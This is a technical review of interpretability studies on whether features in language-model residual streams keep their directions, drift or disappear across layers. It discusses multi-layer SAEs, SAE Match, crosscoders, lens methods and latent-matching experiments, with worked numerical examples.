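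For each direction and layer, Yun and colleagues averaged the 1,000 largest coefficients and called the result an importance score. Plotted against the layer, the scores form fairly smooth curves. Some peak early and slowly decline, while others rise slowly to a peak in the upper layers. They concluded that a strong early feature does not disappear but is carried "all the way to the end with gradually decayed weight", as more features join it.

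This is close to a direct statement of the view, but the curves alone aren't enough evidence for it. The 1,000 largest coefficients at layer 4 may come from different tokens than the 1,000 largest at layer 5. A direction could be active at only one layer for each token, with the layer varying between tokens, and still have a smooth curve. Lawson and colleagues found this pattern in their models, so their results don't contradict the curves from BERT.

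The same paper has better evidence from the word "left". At layer 0, one direction is active for "left" in any sense. Yun and colleagues took sentences from a corpus with human part-of-speech labels and compared the direction's coefficients for "left" as a verb with those for its other uses. The coefficients did not differ at layer 0, but they were higher for the verbs at layer 2, and by layer 4 the two groups hardly overlapped. A classifier using only the layer 4 coefficient identified the verbs with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

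Here the same words appear at every layer. If nearly all the verbs have high coefficients at layer 4 and most already do at layer 2, many individual tokens must have high coefficients at both layers. The feature then persists on the same token along one direction, although this is shown only for one word and over a few early layers.

The example also shows a weakness in treating the direction as the feature. At layer 0 this direction means roughly "the word *left*", and at layer 4 it means "*left* as a verb". Yun and colleagues checked the meaning of other directions by taking the 200 words that activated each one most strongly and counting how many fitted its pattern. These are five of the ten patterns they list:

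| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time span in years | 97% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| Lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| US places written "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
| Unit conversion in brackets, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

The first two rows fit the view that directions are fixed. In the last row, the direction exists from layer 4, but at that layer it responds to brackets and numbers of any kind. If a shared SAE had a latent for this direction that stayed active from layer 4 to layer 10, it would be wrong to conclude that the model had represented a unit conversion throughout.

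### Pairing the latents of separate SAEs

One can also train a separate SAE for each layer and then check whether the dictionaries contain similar directions. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, made this comparison with a method called SAE Match. They used published SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents.

The method pairs the SAE latents of layers A and B by finding the permutation of B's latents that minimizes the total squared distance between paired directions. Because reordering doesn't change the lengths of the directions, this is the same as maximizing the sum of the pairs' dot products. Standard algorithms solve this assignment problem without trying every permutation, and they need only the weights of the two SAEs, not text.

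Suppose there are two latents at each layer, with these dot products:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6, so the method selects that pairing, and A1 is not paired with its closest match.

Balagansky and colleagues added a step called parameter folding. In these SAEs, each latent has a learned threshold θ, and any activation below it becomes zero. Thresholds tend to be higher in later layers, where residual stream vectors are longer. Folding divides a latent's encoder weights by θ and multiplies its decoder direction by θ, which sets every threshold to 1 without changing the SAE's output. For example, with a threshold of 4, an activation of 6 along direction d contributes 6d. After folding, the activation is 1.5 and the direction is 4d, so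 the contribution is still 6d. A folded direction is therefore the latent's smallest nonzero contribution to the reconstruction.

Balagansky and colleagues presented folding as a way to account for the growing stream, but the algebra suggests a slightly different explanation for why it helps. If every threshold at layer B doubled, all the dot products between folded decoder directions would double too, and the best pairing would stay the same. Folding gives more weight to latents with high thresholds and reduces the influence of the encoder weights, which the method also compares. Reducing the encoder's influence may matter more than the growth of the stream, because they found that matching on the encoder alone worked badly, while matching on the decoder alone worked about as well as using both.

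Neuronpedia, a public website, has short descriptions of the latents written by GPT-4o. To judge each pair, a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, compared the two latents' descriptions and labelled them "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment had about 1,600 comparisons.

Almost no pairs were labelled "same" in the early layers, but the number began to rise after about layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues then started from layers 10, 12 and 20 and compared latents with their partners at each later layer. The similarity of the descriptions declined gradually but was still substantial after about five layers, or roughly a fifth of the model's depth.

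### How much the matches show

A one-to-one matching between two layers gives every latent a partner, even if its feature is present at only one of them. It also can't represent a feature that has one latent at layer 12 and two more specific ones at layer 13, since at most one of the two can be the partner. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to one. They also show pairs that are far apart, for which the method evidently found no good match.

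The method also assigned partners in the early layers, and the grader accepted hardly any of them, so the grader does not judge two latents to be the same just because they were paired. But this is only a rough control, because the grader may have rejected some correct pairs. Latents in early layers may respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe, and two poor descriptions of the same feature can easily differ.

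The grader was also fairly lenient. Its instructions included a worked example in which "words related to data labeling and classification" and "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format" received the top score. Two latents with these descriptions might well be active on different words, so "same" here means something like "about the same subject".

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor matching in the early layers mainly to differences in how many latents the SAEs use. In the first six layers, the average number of active latents per vector is 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. Reconstructions from matched latents improved considerably when they switched to SAEs with more even numbers, so the unevenness probably accounts for some of the problem. However, in the SAEs used for the grading, the number stays between 69 and 83 from the seventh layer to the twenty-fifth,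 and "same" labels were still rare until about layer 10. Either the features change quickly in the first ten layers, or something else about those SAEs makes their latents hard to match.

Balagansky and colleagues also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the vector at one layer, moved each activation to the matched latent at the next layer, decoded the result with the next layer's SAE, and let the model continue from there. After layer 10, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But a simpler procedure with no matching did less damage at layer 20. It encodes and decodes the vector with the earlier layer's own SAE and uses the result in place of the next layer's vector. The matched version's small loss is therefore not strong support for persistence. Skipping one layer is fairly harmless because neighbouring vectors are similar, and the matching does not make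 it less harmful.

All this evidence is about dictionaries and averages. Layers 14 and 15 may both have a latent for legal language without the two being active on the same token. Balagansky and colleagues also computed a matching score, the probability that paired latents activate together, and it too was higher in later layers than in early ones. Of their measurements, this is the closest to the question that the multi-layer SAE raised, and it suggests that features persist in later layers. But the directions of paired latents only have to be close enough for the method to match them, so even a high score would be compatible with some change from layer to layer.

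### Concepts that stay over a band of layers

More recent evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the stream at a given layer affects what the model goes on to output, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Given a vector, it produces a ranked list of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to use, now or later in the text.

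In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. At one token in the middle of "crookedly", "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In general, they found meaningful content of this kind from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

Another experiment, whose main measurement did not need the lens, replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". It measured where the token's vector lay on the line between the vectors that the two unmixed names produced at the same layer. In early layers, the vector's position followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it was close to one country's vector or the other's, and the switch between them stayed equally sharp in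 later layers. Once the vector is close to one country's, the information about which country it is seems to stay in the token's column.

Both results are good evidence that information persists across layers, but neither shows that it stays in the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues calculate a separate lens for each layer because they expect representations to change between layers. The vector for "orange" at 50% of the depth therefore differs from the one at 60%, and the line between the vectors for two countries also changes at every layer. They do compare the lens vectors of different layers and find a long middle block with similar geometry, but the comparison uses only the similarities among vectors within each layer. It would give the same result even if all the directions rotated together from one layer to the next.

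The logit lens offers one hint in favour of fixed directions. It uses the same directions at every layer, and according to Gurnee and colleagues it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers. The two lenses closely agree in the last several layers, so the directions for concepts that the model could put into words can't be changing very much there.

The content at the top of the lens's list can also change quickly. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 ranked first at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. A number that loses the top place may still be present in the stream. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the stream, so most of what the stream holds could behave differently.

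### What fixed directions predict

If features kept their directions, the latents of a multi-layer SAE should stay active for as long as the features last, as Lawson and colleagues expected. Some of their results conflict with this expectation less than they appear to. In a 24-layer model, the one-token ratios are compatible with latents that stay active for between two and eight layers, and matched latents in Gemma 2 stay similar over five layers, which is within that range. The heatmaps are hard to explain, because they show most latents active at only one layer on the short prompt.

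As the residual stream's norm grows, the features already in it all shrink by the same proportion relative to the total, so their order doesn't change. A latent drops out of the 32 active ones only when newer features are stronger. Suppose a vector is made of 32 features at right angles. To push out all of them, the next block has to write 32 new features that are each stronger than any of the old ones. The new write is then longer than the old vector, and the cosine similarity between the two layers falls below 0.71. Where neighbouring vectors are more similar than that, some of the old latents should remain active.

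The 0.71 figure is only a rough guide, because real features overlap and an SAE's encoder doesn't rank them by strength alone. But the calculation shows why unchanged directions are not enough to produce single-layer activity. Neighbouring vectors in the larger models are so similar that features that keep their directions should drop out a few at a time over several layers, as the declining curves from BERT suggest. Most latents would switch off after one layer only if blocks erased features soon after writing them, or if the SAE switched to other latents while the features were still present.

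## The view that features persist while their directions change

For a neuron in block 10 to detect a feature, the feature must arrive in the same direction on every prompt, but that direction can differ from the one in which block 3 wrote it. If blocks 4 to 9 rotate the feature the same way every time, training can fit the neuron's weights to the direction that arrives at block 10. A feature could then stay in a token's residual stream for many layers even though no latent with a single direction stayed active for long.

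### A turn of 20 degrees per layer

Suppose block 5 writes a feature with strength 1, and each later block turns it by 20 degrees within the same plane. The dot product of the feature with a latent's direction is the cosine of the angle between them. In the table, latent A's direction matches the feature's direction at layer 5, and latent B's direction is 60 degrees further along the rotation.

| Layer | Total turn | Latent A reads | Latent B reads |
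|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 20° | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 40° | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 80° | 0.17 | 0.94 |

The feature is equally strong at every layer, but latent A detects less and less of it. From layer 7 onwards, latent B detects more of it than A does, so an SAE that keeps only a few latents would probably switch from A to B. The feature's direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.94 between adjacent layers.

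A block can change a feature's direction by adding a fairly small vector. For example, it can turn (1, 0) into (0.94, 0.34) by adding (−0.06, 0.34), which is about a third as long as the feature. If every block did this to every feature, residual stream vectors at neighbouring layers would have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but the latents from layer 5 would detect very little by layer 9. If feature directions were fixed, features could not disappear this quickly while neighbouring layers stayed this similar.

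The −0.06 is small, but without cancellation of this kind, a feature could turn a long way only by growing several times longer. If blocks only added to the feature at right angles to its original direction, latent A's dot product would stay at 1, and by the time the feature had turned 80 degrees it would be 5.8 times its original length.

If features turned 20 degrees per layer, latents would still stay active for more than one layer. In Pythia-70m, the typical latent's nearest neighbour in the dictionary is about 74 degrees away (a cosine similarity of 0.275), so the next latent for a turning feature is at least that far away. If the SAE switches halfway between the two, each latent covers about 74 degrees of turning, or nearly four layers at 20 degrees per layer. For latents to last only one layer, features would have to turn about 74 degrees at every block.

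A feature's direction can turn sharply between neighbouring layers even when the whole vectors at those layers are very similar. Suppose a vector has a component of length 5 that never changes and a feature of strength 1 at right angles to it. If the feature turns by 90 degrees into an unused direction, the old and new vectors still have a cosine similarity of 25 ÷ 26, or about 0.96. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that residual stream activations are highly correlated across layers, with individual entries tending to keep their sign. This is compatible with features whose directions stay fixed, but also with a large stable component and many smaller features that turn quickly.

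The whole vector does turn sharply at one point. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 large and Pythia-160m, the first block turns the stream away from the token embeddings and towards the directions of the final layer, where the model predicts the next token. This turn can't explain the multi-layer SAE results, because it happens before the first layer in Lawson and colleagues' data, which leaves out the embeddings.

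### How a crosscoder works

Tracking a feature whose direction changes across layers requires a dictionary whose latents can have a different direction at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder partly for this purpose in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They ask readers to treat their Anthropic note like results presented at a lab meeting.

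A crosscoder takes in a token's vectors from all L layers and computes one list of activations z for the whole column:

z = ReLU(E(1)x(1) + E(2)x(2) + … + E(L)x(L) + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each layer has its own encoder matrix E(n), and the results are added up before the ReLU, so evidence for a feature can come from any layer. The decoder then rebuilds each layer separately from the same activations:

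x̂(n) = D(n)z + c(n)

Column i of the decoder matrix D(n) gives the direction of latent i at layer n. The column's norm, called the decoder norm, shows how much the latent contributes to that layer, and it may be close to zero at layers where the feature is absent. If the feature "the text is in French" has one direction at layer 5 and another at layer 9, a single latent can represent it at both layers.

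Training minimises

sum over layers of |x(n) − x̂(n)|² + λ × sum over latents of zᵢ × (|dᵢ(1)| + |dᵢ(2)| + … + |dᵢ(L)|)

where dᵢ(n) is latent i's direction at layer n and λ sets how strongly training penalises activity. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1 at each of three layers. Its penalty is 2 × 3 = 6 (times λ), exactly what three separate single-layer latents would cost. Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating the three directions as one long vector, whose length is √3, which would have reduced the penalty to about 3.5. That would have given latents a discount for spreading over several layers. They chose the version without the discount, which also makes the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs.

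The crosscoder also changes what counts as the same feature. Features at two layers are the same if they are active on the same tokens, whereas in the BERT dictionary and the multi-layer SAE they must share a direction.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a crosscoder with an imaginary circuit. Features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers. The MLPs at the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three layers. Separate SAEs for each layer need 13 latents, ten for features 1 and 2 and three for feature 3. A diagram of the circuit needs ten arrows to show features persisting between layers and four to show the computation. An ideal crosscoder needs three latents, one for each feature.

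Cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits, apply the same idea to MLPs. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, each latent reads from the stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, with a separate learned direction for each. Without this, a transcoder for each layer would tend to rediscover the same feature repeatedly. Barez and colleagues similarly describe crosscoders as letting features "jump" over layers that merely pass them on. These are reasons to build a tool that allows directions to change, but experiments are needed to show whether directions do change.

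### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They first scaled each layer's vectors so that every layer counted about equally.

For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. It took more computation to train, because a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes about as much as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each. With large amounts of training computation, it needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. For a given reconstruction error, though, the crosscoder had far fewer active latents across the whole model, since a feature is counted once in the crosscoder but may be counted up to 18 times in the SAEs.

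A crosscoder latent contributes to all the layers in fixed proportions. If a feature were present only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, a single latent would describe it badly, because it would add something to both layers on both tokens. The crosscoder could therefore save latents only if much of the stream's content recurs at several layers on the same token.

The decoder norms show how many layers a feature recurs in. In a random sample of 50 latents, most had their largest norm at one layer and smaller norms on either side. Some norms dropped suddenly, but more often they declined gradually, and many latents had a substantial norm at most or all of the 18 layers.

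Lindsey and colleagues also tried restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved fairly steadily as they widened the window from one layer to the whole model, which suggests that there is no typical number of layers over which a feature lasts. If most features lasted about five layers, a window of five should have captured most of the benefit. In another variant, each latent took its input from a single layer and had to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. This version needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder to reach the same loss. So information from one layer helps to reconstruct the later ones, but adding information from the other layers helps considerably more.

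Lindsey and colleagues give examples of three ways a latent's direction can behave across layers. One latent's direction changed over about as many layers as its norm took to fade, another's was fairly stable wherever its norm was large, and a third latent persisted throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly. Among 36 randomly chosen latents, most had directions that were far more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the residual connections do not simply carry these features forward.

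A feature's direction can be "more stable than chance" and still change a lot between layers. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to zero, so a similarity of 0.3 between layers 5 and 10 would be well above chance, even though the direction would have turned by more than 70 degrees.

The larger uncertainty is whether one feature has changed direction or a second feature has replaced it. Imagine that early layers represent "the word *Paris*" and later layers represent "a city in France". The second is active on nearly every token where the first is, so a crosscoder might well give them one latent with two directions. By the crosscoder's definition this is a single feature whose direction drifts, though most people would call it two features, the first of which led to the second. The gradual change in norms across layers is also ambiguous.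 Lindsey and colleagues point out that several layers may build a feature together, or one layer may write it and the next amplify it. The norms themselves are also in doubt, since *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that only one or two layers effectively drive a typical latent's activation even when its norms are evenly spread.

### What one MLP does to a feature

A crosscoder trained around a single MLP gives a closer view of how a feature's direction might change. In one such experiment, the encoder received only the residual stream just before the MLP, and the decoder reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Each latent therefore had two decoder directions, one for the feature in the stream before the MLP and one for what the MLP wrote when the feature was present.

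Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of each latent's two directions and found three clear groups. Some latents were almost entirely in the stream before the MLP, some almost entirely in the MLP's output, and some in both. Those found mainly in the output look like features that the MLP has just computed, and they were often more abstract than their inputs. For example, one was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for those particular words.

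The features found in both places matter most for the drift view. When one of these features was present, the MLP wrote something for it, but usually not in the direction the feature already had. On average, the two directions had a weak positive relationship, which varied a lot. Lindsey and colleagues infer that MLPs relay many features in a different direction without any real computation, and suggest that this may be why directions drift from layer to layer.

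The MLP's output is added to the stream, so when the MLP writes a feature along a new axis, the feature's total direction changes. If the feature has strength 1 and the MLP adds 0.5 at right angles, the total direction turns by about 27 degrees, but the component along the old direction is still 1. A latent with the old direction should still detect the feature unless something also cancels part of that component. The experiment shows where a new component could come from, but it doesn't show that the old one goes away.

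### SAEs applied to other layers

If directions drift, an SAE trained on one layer should do steadily worse on layers further away. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) reports measurements of this from GPT-2 small, made for a different purpose. Dorrell derived mathematical conditions that the latents of an ideal SAE should satisfy, then tested whether a real SAE would break them on data it was not trained on. One test applied a published layer 8 SAE, with 24,576 latents, to other layers on the same tokens.

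The last column below is a rough calculation that is not in Dorrell's paper. When a feature turns by an angle θ, its latent detects and rebuilds only cos θ of it, and so misses sin²θ of the feature's squared length. The column gives the angle at which this loss would account for all the increase in error over the layer 8 level.

| Layer | FVU | Increase over layer 8 | Equivalent turn |
|---|---|---|---|
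| 4 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 53° |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 35° |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 24° |
| 8 | 0.14 | – | – |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 19° |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.24 | none |

One layer away from layer 8, the error is consistent with feature directions turning by about 20 degrees, and it grows with distance as the drift view predicts. The same calculation for Pythia-70m, using the SAEs that Lawson and colleagues applied one layer too late, gives 32 to 38 degrees per layer. Since the latents are about 74 degrees apart, each would stay active for about two layers. In a six-layer model, runs of two layers correspond to a one-token ratio of roughly 10%, the top of the range Lawson and colleagues measured. Drift at this rate would therefore produce short runs of activity, but longer ones than the heatmaps suggest.

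These angles could be too large, because the calculation counts all the extra error as turning, including any from new features or a shifted average. They could also be too small, because other latents in the dictionary may cover part of a feature's new direction and hide some of the turn.

Turning alone can't explain the result at layer 10, because a latent that misses a turned feature entirely only leaves it unexplained, which can't push the FVU above 1. Dorrell also found that the leftover error had a standard deviation of 66 at layer 10, compared with about 3 at layer 8, so something large in the stream must have changed in size or position.

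One latent was active on 1 to 3% of tokens at layer 8 but on 84 to 99% at layer 10. Another was active on 6 to 38% of the first 40 tokens of a passage at layer 8, and on all of them at layer 6. A rare feature is unlikely to have become almost universal within two layers. More probably, some component that most tokens share, perhaps related to position, has a different value at those layers and happens to overlap with the latent's direction. A latent could therefore stay active from layer 8 to layer 10 without the feature it represents at layer 8 persisting.

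Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, ran a similar test across the full depth of Pythia-12B. They ran the model on exam questions, took the vector at the last token of each, and trained small SAEs on these vectors, with 512 latents and only one active at a time. Then they applied the SAEs from a few layers to all the others.

Latents from the SAEs trained on layers 10 and 15 were active mainly around their own training layer. Those from the layer 30 SAE stayed active over a wider range of upper layers. For the SAEs trained on layers 0 and 2, activity fell sharply in the middle of the model and partly recovered at the end. Latents for history and business, for instance, stopped activating after the third block and became active again at the last one.

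Local activity in the middle layers fits the drift view. The similarity between the first and last layers doesn't fit a steady turn, because a direction that kept turning would have no particular reason to come back. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers may deal with details of particular tokens while the middle layers work on something else. If so, the early features might persist in other directions through the middle layers, or the last layers might compute them again, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

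The test is also coarse, because only one latent is active per vector and a latent is inactive whenever another has a larger activation. A shift in the average vector could give a few latents the largest activation on almost every question, and the rest would then be inactive whether or not their features were still present.

### Predicting a later layer from an earlier one

If a feature's direction changes in the same way on every prompt, a fixed map from one layer to a later one should capture the change. *ReSAE* fits such maps, and they explain a large fraction of the variance between layers six blocks apart in Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma 2 9B, the fraction falls as the gap grows from four to six to eight layers.

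The linear fit shows that much of what a later layer holds is a consistent linear function of what an earlier layer held. It doesn't show that feature directions change, because copying the vector unchanged is also a linear map. To test for change, one would have to compare the variance explained by the fitted map with the variance explained by copying. The difference would measure drift for the stream as a whole.

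The intervention results are evidence about whether the model uses this predictable part. *ReSAE* replaces the vectors at several layers with reconstructions and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. For each later layer, the reconstruction is the map's prediction from the reconstructed earlier layer plus the later SAE's reconstruction of what the map fails to predict.

Replacing the vectors at all four selected layers of Pythia-1.4B with the new SAEs' reconstructions, computed from the unmodified model's vectors, raised the cross-entropy loss from 2.260 to 2.398 at k = 320, a smaller increase than with ordinary SAEs. In a harder test, errors from earlier replacements affected the input to later ones. Ordinary SAEs did better in this test when few latents were active, and the new SAEs did better at k = 160 and 320. In Gemma 2 9B, the loss in the harder test rose by 0.74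 to 1.09 with the new SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

The new SAEs achieved this while reconstructing less of the stream. In Pythia, they explained 78 to 86% of the variance, compared with 82 to 90% for ordinary SAEs. So the parts of the stream that the linear map preserves seem to include much of what matters for the model's predictions, as one would expect if later layers still used features from six blocks earlier. But ordinary SAEs were usually better in a test that removes a misleading attribute, such as one that happens to correlate with the right answer, by switching off the latents associated with it. These results support the drift view only in part, because a map can predict a later feature from an earlier one even if the earlier one hasn't persisted.

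### Do directions settle?

Directions may turn faster in some parts of a model than in others. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) looked for the depth at which they stop turning, using 29 models and 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and urgency. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of passages, with one passage in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. The concept's direction at a layer is the difference between the average final-token vectors of the two groups. Henry then divided each model's depth into segments around the layers where the groups were easiest to separate. A concept had about two segments per model.

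The directions at the start and end of a segment had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, which corresponds to a turn of about 73 degrees. The largest turn in a single layer was typically about 52 degrees. Some of this turning is estimation error, but probably not most of it. When Henry estimated the same direction separately from each half of the pairs, the two estimates had a similarity of 0.97 in most of the models tested. That check used the layers where the concept was clearest, and Henry acknowledges that estimates at the start of a segment are likely to be noisier. The average also depends on how finely one divides the depth, since directions can turn more over longer segments.

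Henry describes the direction at the end of a segment as settled. The evidence for this is the similarity between that direction and the one at the next layer, which averages 0.828 in the cases where there is a next layer. That is still a turn of 34 degrees in one step, more than in the example at the start of this section. Henry did not measure whether the direction then holds until the output. Nor does the end of a segment appear to be a special place. Removing the concept's direction there did more damage to the concept than removing it at comparable control layers in 53% of cases, which is no better than chance. (This comes from the paper's second version, which withdraws several claims made in the first.)

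The study establishes fairly well that a concept can remain separable on the same tokens while the best direction for separating it changes a great deal. The directions also carry the concept, since removing one reduced the separation at the final layer by 66% on average, whereas removing a random direction had almost no effect. But a difference between two averages can combine many features. Early layers may distinguish positive from negative reviews by words such as "awful", and later layers by whether the reviewer would recommend the film. The difference between the averages would then change direction as the second feature replaced the first, even if neither feature changed direction.

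### What would count against the view

If features drift, turning the same way every time, a latent active at layer 5 should have the same successor at layer 6 on nearly every token, with a similar activation. If features are instead short-lived and later layers compute new ones from them, the successor should depend on the context. For example, a latent for the word "bank" at layer 5 might be followed by a latent about money on one token and one about rivers on another. A table of which latent follows which in a multi-layer SAE would help greatly to distinguish these two views, and widely varying successors would be strong evidence against drift.

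Interventions could also test this view. Researchers could remove a feature's direction at layer 5 and see whether its supposed continuation at layer 6 disappears, then restore only the continuation and see whether later layers behave normally. If the blocks after layer 6 depended on the old direction rather than the new one, the feature would not have moved in any sense relevant to the model's computation. The tuned lens experiment was too indirect to be strong evidence for or against the view.

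The multi-layer SAE's many-token ratio was at least 54% in the real models, which is some evidence against the drift view. If the feature for French text had one direction at layer 5 and a different one at layer 9 on every prompt, a latent with the layer 5 direction should be active near layer 5 whenever the text is French, and hardly ever elsewhere. If all features changed direction this way, every latent would have its own narrow band of layers, and the many-token ratio would be low.

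Unrelated features may share latents. The direction for French at layer 5 might represent something else at layer 12, and an SAE that doesn't receive the layer number as input would use one latent for both. The text that activates the latent at layer 5 should then have little in common with the text that activates it at layer 12. Larger dictionaries should also have less sharing, so their latents should be active over narrower ranges of layers. The evidence on this second prediction is mixed, because different measures of spread across layers give conflicting results for larger dictionaries.

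Alternatively, a feature's direction might start to turn whenever a block writes the feature, so that the direction depends on how many blocks have passed since then. Latents would then be active at different layers on different tokens, as observed. But a feature for French text would have one direction at block 10 if block 3 had written it and another if block 6 had, and a neuron with fixed input weights could not detect both equally well.

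## The view that features are short-lived

A feature may be useful for only a few layers. One block might compute it, the next one or two use it, and a later block then merge it into a broader feature, split it into narrower ones or cancel it. In "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", for example, the number 21 has no further use once the model has computed 42. If most features were like this, latents would usually be active at a single layer even if each feature kept the same direction across layers and the SAE worked perfectly.

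### Matching latents by the tokens that activate them

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for features that come and go in GPT-2 small. They used published SAEs with 24,576 latents each, one for the vectors entering each of the 12 blocks, so layer 0 is the embedding and layer 5 is the stream just after the fifth block. They ran the model on 10 million tokens from the Pile and compared every latent with every latent at the next layer, about 600 million pairs for each step from one layer to the next. They used four measures:

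- Pearson correlation is high when the two activations rise and fall together from token to token.
- Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
- Sufficiency is the share of the earlier latent's tokens on which the later one is also active.
- Necessity is the share of the later latent's tokens on which the earlier one is also active.

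For the last three, a latent counts as active if it reaches at least 20% of its highest activation.

In an invented example, the earlier latent is active on 100 of the 10 million tokens, and both latents have the same activation whenever they are active.

| Tokens on which the later latent is active | Pearson | Jaccard | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
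| 80 of the 100 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 40 of the 100 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| All 100 and 200 others | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

None of the measures uses the latents' directions. If a feature's direction changes between two layers and both SAEs have a latent for it, the two latents are still active on the same tokens and their correlation stays high. A change in direction alone should therefore not make a feature seem to disappear, though it can in a multi-layer SAE.

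Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passed through if it has a correlation of at least 0.95 with some latent at the next layer, and as disappearing otherwise. A latent appears if no latent at the previous layer matches it. By this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the proportion rises to 80% in later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops from the stream.

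If half of the latents passed through at each step, however long they had already lasted, half of them would exist at only one layer, a quarter would exist at exactly two, and the average lifetime would be two layers. If only a fifth passed through, 80% would exist at only one layer. Lifetimes this short could produce the heatmaps from the multi-layer SAE.

Some features do last for several layers, such as the "panic" feature that Balcells and colleagues describe, which has one latent at each layer from 0 to 5. Its latents at adjacent layers have correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, so they respond to almost the same tokens. GPT-3.5 still described them rather differently, for example as "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" and "instances of the word 'panic'". The first latent is at the embedding, which contains only the token and its position, so the feature probably represents the word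 itself.

The panic feature shows that not all features are short-lived, but most still could be. If each latent had a 50% chance of passing through at each step, one in 64 would last six steps, or about 380 of the latents at layer 0.

### Merging and splitting

A latent without a close match at the next layer may have contributed to a new latent there. Balcells and colleagues looked for later latents that have a necessity of at least 0.999 with exactly two earlier latents. One such latent, at layer 2, is active on mentions of Estonia. It is almost never active unless two latents at layer 1 are also active, one described as "locations and countries in the Baltic region" and the other as place names, especially in Estonia. This resembles an AND gate, whose output is on only if both inputs are on.

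High sufficiency gives something closer to an OR gate. For example, a layer 1 latent for the word "Life" is active whenever either of two layer 0 latents is active. One is for organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other is for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

The comparison with logic gates is only partly justified. High necessity means that the Estonia latent requires both inputs, but it might be inactive on many tokens where both are active. The "Life" latent might be active on tokens where neither of its inputs is. Errors also accumulate with the number of inputs. If two earlier latents each have a necessity of 99%, both are active on at least 98% of the tokens where the later latent is active.

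Other latents become more specialised. At layer 2, one latent is active on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent at layer 4 is active only on evidence in court. In another pair, the layer 5 latent is active on "special" in several contexts, and the layer 7 latent is active on "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. Balcells and colleagues found these examples with an algorithm that groups latents with many strong links between them.

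Specialisation can cause a feature to be counted as disappearing even though its information persists. Suppose an "evidence" latent is followed by three latents, for law, economics and science, each active on a third of the original's tokens. Each has a correlation of only about 0.58 with the original, so the original is counted as disappearing and the other three as new. But each of the three still indicates that the word is "evidence", and the model may even have kept the original direction and added the context to it.

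### How strict the threshold is

In the invented example, the later latent active on 80 of the 100 tokens has a correlation of 0.89, so the earlier latent counts as having disappeared. To pass the 0.95 threshold, the later latent would have to be active on at least 91 of the 100 tokens. Many people would say that a feature still present on 80% of its tokens had mostly persisted.

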